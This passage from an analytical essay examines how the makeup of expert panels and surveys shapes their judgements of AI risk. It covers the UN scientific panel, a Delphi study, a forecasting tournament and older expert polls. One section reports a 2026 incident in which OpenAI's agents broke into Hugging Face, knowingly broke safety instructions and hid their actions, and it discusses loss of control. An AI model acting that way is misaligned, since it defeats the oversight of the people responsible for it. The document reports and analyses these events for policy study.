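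They also criticised the panel for relying on developers' evidence while warning that developers test their own systems. The panel's account of AI's hacking abilities supports this criticism, because it draws heavily on Anthropic's descriptions of its own model. Their other example, the estimate of how quickly AI agents are becoming able to take on longer tasks, is weaker because it comes from METR, an outside evaluator. In a United Nations press release, Amandeep Gill, the official who coordinates the secretariat, called the findings on unequal benefits "independently verified", but the panel had reviewed existing research and run no tests of its own.

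*How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (Salvaggio, 2026) traced a similar problem to the panel's definition of AI. In 2019 the OECD had defined AI systems as pursuing "human-defined objectives", but the UN panel wrote of systems that "perceive, learn and act" and did not mention the people who set their goals. The panel also wrote that chatbots had "developed sycophancy", although companies had trained and released them that way. Salvaggio blamed Bengio's focus on existential risk and the search for consensus among 40 people.

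The definition does leave out developers, but not necessarily because of Bengio. Many of the members work in machine learning, where it is common to describe machines as learning from experience. Salvaggio's claim that the report effectively leaves out the people responsible is also too strong. The panel wrote that AI persuasion is "engineered, not inevitable", called design and deployment decisions the main drivers of harm, and noted that private firms decide on training data, safeguards and release.

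### The first thematic brief and after

In July the panel listed subjects for future briefs, which included the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance but not loss of control. OpenAI's agents then broke into Hugging Face, and the panel made the incident the subject of its first brief, released on 21 September 2026 as world leaders gathered in New York.

In the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026 Incident* (2026), Bengio said people could lose control of an AI system when three conditions occur together: it has a misaligned goal, it is able to pursue that goal, and nothing in its environment stops it. He said all three had now occurred together in a real system. The panel's immediate lesson was that OpenAI had neglected basic cybersecurity. It was more concerned that current training can lead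 agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it did not find the uncertainty reassuring.

The panel defined loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. This definition is easier to meet than the strict one in the International AI Safety Report, so the same incident could count as loss of control in one of Bengio's reports but not the other.

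The choice of subject seems to reflect events more than the panel's membership, which had not changed since July. But the brief also addressed a long-standing concern of the co-chair, and Oweke had warned that briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than annual reports.

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, asked why the panel had picked this incident before all others. They argued that it had presented a company's oversight failure as a technical puzzle and sidelined corporate liability. The panel had criticised the company's security and recommended incident reporting and independent scrutiny, so the dispute is largely about emphasis. The two explanations are also compatible, since a company can be responsible both for training agents that ignore instructions and for failing to isolate them.

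Four days after the brief, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the companies it assessed, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. This strengthens the case for public declarations of interests, since readers would otherwise depend on journalists to discover such ties. It does not show that a donor changed a finding, and the panel had just published a brief critical of OpenAI.

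Guterres, who proposed all 40 members, is stepping down after a decade in office. The present members' terms run until early 2029, so under the current procedure his successor will propose the next members. Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues argue in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (2026) that the choice of the next secretary-general is critical for the UN's work on AI. The panel's next annual report is due for the second Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027.

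## Surveys and forecasting panels that compare experts by field

Four-fifths of the UN panel's members are computer scientists or AI researchers, and their report doesn't show what a panel of economists or philosophers would have written. Since 2009, no convenor has given the same assignment to two differently composed panels at the same time, so the rosters show only a correlation between panels' membership and their conclusions. Surveys allow a more direct comparison because a researcher can give the same questionnaire to several groups of experts.

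### The Delphi study of 272 specialists

Saeri and colleagues ran a Delphi study with 272 participants in three rounds, in September, October and November 2025, and published the results in June 2026. Of these participants, 214 completed all three rounds.

Participants needed at least two years of relevant work or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk or governance. The researchers wrote to people on their own list, asked participants to suggest colleagues, recruited through professional networks and let people nominate themselves. They could track responses for the first two routes, where 163 of the 826 people invited (20 per cent) took part.

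| Employer type | Participants |
|---|---|
| Universities | 102 |
| Other research organisations | 54 |
| Frontier AI companies | 9 |
| Other companies | 30 |
| Governments | 12 |
| Other organisations | 20 |
| **Total who gave an employer** | **227** |

Of the 211 participants who gave a region, 79 per cent were from North America or Europe. Three participants were from Latin America and the Caribbean, and two were from Africa.

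The researchers asked participants which of the 24 risks they had relevant knowledge of, but the published breakdown of the sample does not include disciplines. The most common answers were opaque AI systems (163 people) and failures of governance (155). Counts were lower for AI that pursues its own goals (125), discrimination (100) and environmental harm (34). The average participant claimed expertise in more than eight risks, so these answers indicate people's interests more than their fields.

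For each risk, participants divided 100 points among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was within five years if nobody took new precautions. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than 100 billion dollars in losses, or the collapse of democracy worldwide. The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity.

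| Risk | People claiming expertise | Average severity (1 to 5) | Probability of catastrophe by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, such as deception, hacking and self-copying | 120 | 3.49 | 21.5% |
| Competition that leads developers or states to release unsafe systems | 68 | 3.49 | 16.6% |
| Use of AI for weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 3.49 | 21.0% |
| Concentration of power and unfair sharing of benefits | 80 | 3.47 | 18.0% |
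| False or misleading information | 71 | 3.44 | 12.8% |

The averages are too close for the order to mean much. The list also includes concerns from both sides of the divide between the safety and ethics literatures. Safety researchers write a lot about dangerous capabilities, and many people in the ethics community worry about concentrated power and false information.

### A different group of raters for each risk

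Participants rated severity only for the risks in which they claimed expertise, so the severity ranking comes from 24 overlapping panels, the smallest with 34 members. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people may study a risk because they think it is grave, which would lead each panel to rate its own risk as more severe. This bias would matter most for risks with few raters, such as environmental harm, which was one of only five risks that still had a probability of catastrophe above 10 per cent when participants assumed sensible, affordable precautions.

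All the participants also chose the three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8 per cent, followed by concentration of power (23.5 per cent) and large-scale disinformation and surveillance (22.1 per cent). An even spread of choices would have given each risk 12.5 per cent, about half the leading risk's share.

The two rankings agree on some risks but not on others. Overreliance on AI, which includes emotional dependence on chatbots, ranked 8th among the top concerns but 20th for severity. This may be because the 111 people who knew the subject were less worried about it than everyone else, but the questions also differed. The severity scale measured the size of a disaster across ten kinds of harm, including deaths, financial loss, damage to infrastructure and loss of privacy. None of these clearly fits a gradual loss of skill or judgement. The scale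 would probably miss the worry of one participant, who chose overreliance as a top concern because it develops silently and is very hard to reverse once institutions depend on it.

A cleaner test would compare the top concerns of people with different kinds of expertise, since everybody answered the question about top concerns. Saeri and colleagues don't report this comparison in their paper or its supplement, and they don't compare top concerns by region or employer type either. Their data are public, so other researchers could try it, although people who each claim eight kinds of expertise would be hard to sort into groups.

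The comments in the supplement show that specialists in the same risk can disagree completely. In the comments on AI that pursues its own goals, one participant thought it quite likely that a serious mismatch between an AI system's goals and people's would go undetected at a critical moment. Others thought AI had no goals of its own, and that any harm would come from the human values built into it. Saeri and colleagues found that opinions differed most on the probability of catastrophe, especially for risks with no historical record.

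### Specialists and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had 169 participants. About half were specialists in AI, biological threats, nuclear weapons, climate change or existential risk in general. The rest were "superforecasters", people with a proven record of accurate predictions, mostly about events less than two years away. The tournament ran from June to October 2022, ending a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so its estimates are now dated.

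Participants first made their own forecasts, then explained and debated them in teams. The organisers paid for persuasive arguments. They also paid participants for accurately predicting each other's forecasts, because nobody can check a prediction about 2100 for decades.

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median specialist put the chance of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, at 6 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at 1 per cent. The two groups were furthest apart on AI. The median AI specialist gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100, about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent.

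These figures are far lower than the Delphi study's 21.5 per cent for dangerous capabilities, but the two studies defined catastrophe differently. Saeri and colleagues set the threshold at a million deaths or 100 billion dollars in losses, while the tournament set it at about 800 million deaths. The gap is therefore not evidence that the Delphi participants were more alarmed than the AI specialists of 2022.

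Four months of discussion changed few minds, even among the most active participants. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, and did so more freely on distant questions because they had less reason to fear being proved wrong. They note that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts only for the long run. These participants also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

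The format may be part of the reason. In the discussion below the announcement, several participants described slow written exchanges. One remembered waiting more than a week for feedback in a team of a dozen people, most of them anonymous. Most of the panels in this history met in person or by video, and members who can question each other directly may be easier to persuade. Mitchell, for example, left the 2009 AAAI meeting more concerned than when he arrived.

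The Forecasting Research Institute also found that people who gave high risk estimates for AI tended to give high estimates for biological and nuclear risks too. A general tendency to expect disaster, or to take warnings about it seriously, fits this pattern better than knowledge of AI, which is little help in estimating the risk of nuclear war. This tendency would affect a panel's estimates whatever its members' fields were.

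### Who predicted AI progress better

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers, including several about AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probability each group had assigned to the actual outcome on four measures of AI ability.

| Outcome | AI specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
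| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Specialists and superforecasters both underestimated AI, but superforecasters did so by a wider margin. On climate technology, specialists made the larger error. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost 3.50 dollars a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected 4.50 dollars, but the actual price was 7.50 dollars. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

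A similar difference appears in a later study by the same institute, apparently its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes the study's forecasts of when AI will beat superforecasters at forecasting. The median superforecaster expected this by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033. The quoted results combine all the experts, so they do not show whether economists and AI scientists disagreed.

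In all three cases, the people closest to a technology or skill expected it to advance fastest. With so few cases, this could be a coincidence. If it is a real tendency, a panel of AI researchers will probably expect faster progress than a panel of outsiders, and AI progress since 2022 suggests that the researchers would be more accurate.

The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the short-term questions and their estimates of long-term risk, so a convenor could not have used those scores to decide whether to trust the participants who were more worried or those who were less worried.

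### One questionnaire, four groups

An older survey, Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), compared experts by the group they were recruited from. The same short questionnaire went to about 550 people in late 2012 and 2013, and 170 responded. Respondents estimated when machines would be able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person, and how good or bad the long-run effect on humanity would be.

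The first group had attended a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI. Most of its members did no technical work, and many were sceptical of claims about rapid progress. The second group had attended two conferences on artificial general intelligence in Oxford in December 2012, and nearly all of them did technical work. The third consisted of members of the Greek association for AI, which admits only published researchers. The fourth came from the 100 most cited living authors in AI, who were mostly senior and often American.

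| Group | Answers / invitations | Median year for a 50% chance of such machines | Average probability of existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory conference | 43 / 88 | 2048 | 18% |
| General intelligence conferences | 72 / 111 | 2040 | 24% |
| Greek AI association | 26 / about 250 | 2050 | 6% |
| Most cited AI authors | 29 / 100 | 2050 | 8% |

The groups roughly agreed on when the technology would arrive, with medians only ten years apart, but they disagreed sharply about how dangerous it would be, with the highest average four times the lowest.

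Müller and Bostrom give respondents' disciplines only for the whole sample, which had 107 computer scientists, 20 philosophers, 14 psychologists or cognitive scientists, 10 mathematicians or physicists, and 19 others. They describe the disagreement about danger as one between "theoretical" and "technical" groups, and count the first two groups as theoretical. This conflicts with their own statement that the great majority of people at the general intelligence conferences did technical work. The most worried group and the most cited authors had similar jobs but went to different meetings. In the most worried group, 46 per cent thought that copying a whole human brain in software could contribute most to high-level machine intelligence, while none of the most cited authors chose that option.

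Müller and Bostrom cite a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists from the early 1970s. Of those who answered a question about machines taking over human affairs, about half called the risk negligible and most of the rest called it substantial.

### How an average moves when nobody changes their mind

The first two groups, drawn from conferences that Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted, had response rates of 49 and 65 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for the Greek association and 29 per cent for the most cited authors. People from the general intelligence conferences therefore made up a fifth of those invited but 42 per cent of those who answered.

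This affected the headline results. Müller and Bostrom give 18 per cent as the average probability of existential catastrophe across all respondents, and the rounded group averages in the table produce about 17 per cent. Weighting the same four averages by the number of people invited from each group would produce about 12 per cent. The overall median year was 2040, the same as for the general intelligence group, while the medians for the other three groups were 2048 or 2050.

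The effect is easier to see with only two groups. Suppose a panel has 17 members, as the AI100 panels of 2016 and 2021 did. Members from the general intelligence conferences put the probability of catastrophe at 24 per cent, and the rest, who are highly cited authors, put it at 8 per cent. If *s* is the share of members from the conferences, the panel's average is 24*s* + 8(1 − *s*), or 8 + 16*s*, per cent.

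| Members from the conferences | Highly cited authors | Panel's average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17 | 8.0% |
| 3 | 14 | 10.8% |
| 8 | 9 | 15.5% |
| 14 | 3 | 21.2% |
| 17 | 0 | 24.0% |

Moving from three conference members to 14 nearly doubles the average, although no one's opinion changes. The median can move even more abruptly, from 8 per cent with eight conference members to 24 per cent with nine, so replacing one person triples it. Real groups would show a smoother change, because opinions within each group vary widely.

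The calculation also assumes that members do not persuade one another. The tournament suggests that this is roughly true for long-term risk, at least when people argue in writing. But most panels negotiate a text instead of averaging their members' estimates, and the rules of negotiation can matter as much as the number of seats. The European Commission's expert group reduced its section on long-term risk to a footnote after two of its 52 members reportedly threatened to leave, a far larger effect than two estimates would have had on an average.

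### Which academics warn about long-term risk in Swedish newspapers

In *Setting the AI Agenda*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) studied what people wrote about unprompted, rather than how experts answered survey questions. They searched the opinion pages of Swedish newspapers from 2000 to October 2023 and found 74 articles that were really about AI. Three readers trained in economics, computer science and political science judged whether each article's main argument concerned a short-term risk, a long-term risk or no risk. Short-term risks were concrete problems in the present or near future, such as biased face recognition, while long-term risks were hypothetical or existential.

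Academics wrote 31 of the articles, and people from industry and universities wrote four more together. The table sorts these authors by discipline.

| Discipline | Long-term risk | Short-term risk | No risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 0 | 13 | 2 |
| Social science | 0 | 8 | 1 |
| Business administration | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Economics | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Philosophy | 3 | 1 | 1 |
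| Neuroscience | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Other | 2 | 2 | 2 |

No computer scientist wrote mainly about long-term risk, but mathematicians, economists and philosophers did so in 10 of their 16 entries. This is the clearest difference between fields in any of these studies, and it is evidence against the idea that fear of advanced AI comes from the people who build it.

The numbers are much weaker evidence than they look, however. The entries add up to 53, but academics wrote or co-wrote only 35 articles, so an article by several authors evidently counts once for each discipline. The economists, philosophers and neuroscientists may have signed some of the same articles. One person wrote all four of the mathematicians' articles on long-term risk. Bruinsma and colleagues do not name this person, but they describe Olle Häggström, who had helped Metzinger with the European guidelines, as a leading voice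 in the Swedish debate.

Newspaper editors also act somewhat like panel convenors, because they decide which articles to print. A computer scientist who worries about long-term risk may prefer to write about something readers already encounter, or may find that editors want an expert on face recognition. Moa Johansson, one of the researchers, had co-written two of the 74 articles, including one headlined, in translation, "Scaremongering about AI hides the real problems". Her colleagues classified both.

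The Swedish result is also weak evidence about computer scientists elsewhere. Bengio and Russell, both computer scientists, have given prominent warnings about loss of control. Only 11 of the 74 Swedish articles concerned long-term risk, and none of those came from politicians or non-governmental organisations.

### Did the belief come before the field?

All these studies depend on volunteers, and people with strong opinions about AI risk have more reason to volunteer. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and well-known critic of AI who had spoken at Müller and Bostrom's 2011 conference, told them, "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire." To learn what non-respondents thought, Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 of them to reply, and three did. Two of the three belonged to the survey's group of most cited authors, and they expected human-level machines sooner than that group's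 mean and median. The third, from the philosophy conference group, gave a year later than that group's median but earlier than its mean. Three answers can't show much about the hundreds who did not reply.

Self-selection affected the tournament's two groups differently. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement noted that about 42 per cent of the specialists had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters, and that 51 per cent of the specialists dropped out, compared with 19 per cent of the superforecasters. The specialists who finished were therefore an unusual group, with many ties to a movement that had long treated AI as a leading danger. The gap between the specialists' 3 per cent and the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent may reflect those ties as much as any knowledge of AI.

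The wording of a question can also change answers by more than the groups differ from each other. The same researchers asked members of the public about extinction, and the median answer was 5 per cent when the question asked for a percentage but about 1 in 15 million when it asked for odds. Specialists are probably less affected by wording, because many already had settled opinions, but nobody tested whether the 3 per cent figure would have been similar if they had been asked for odds.

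Even a perfect sample would not show whether people become alarmed through years of work on AI safety or take up that work because they are already alarmed. Visitors to the general intelligence conferences had chosen to attend, and the Delphi participants had chosen the risks they studied. Whichever came first, the work or the alarm, a survey would find that safety specialists worry more about catastrophe, and a convenor who invited them would get a more worried panel. But only if the work came first would they have learned something from it that other experts had missed.

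Saeri and colleagues suggest questioning experts repeatedly as AI advances and reweighting samples to better represent different groups. Repeated questioning would show whether people's estimates rise after they enter a field or were already high when they arrived, though to answer that properly, researchers would have to start with students who had not yet chosen what to study.
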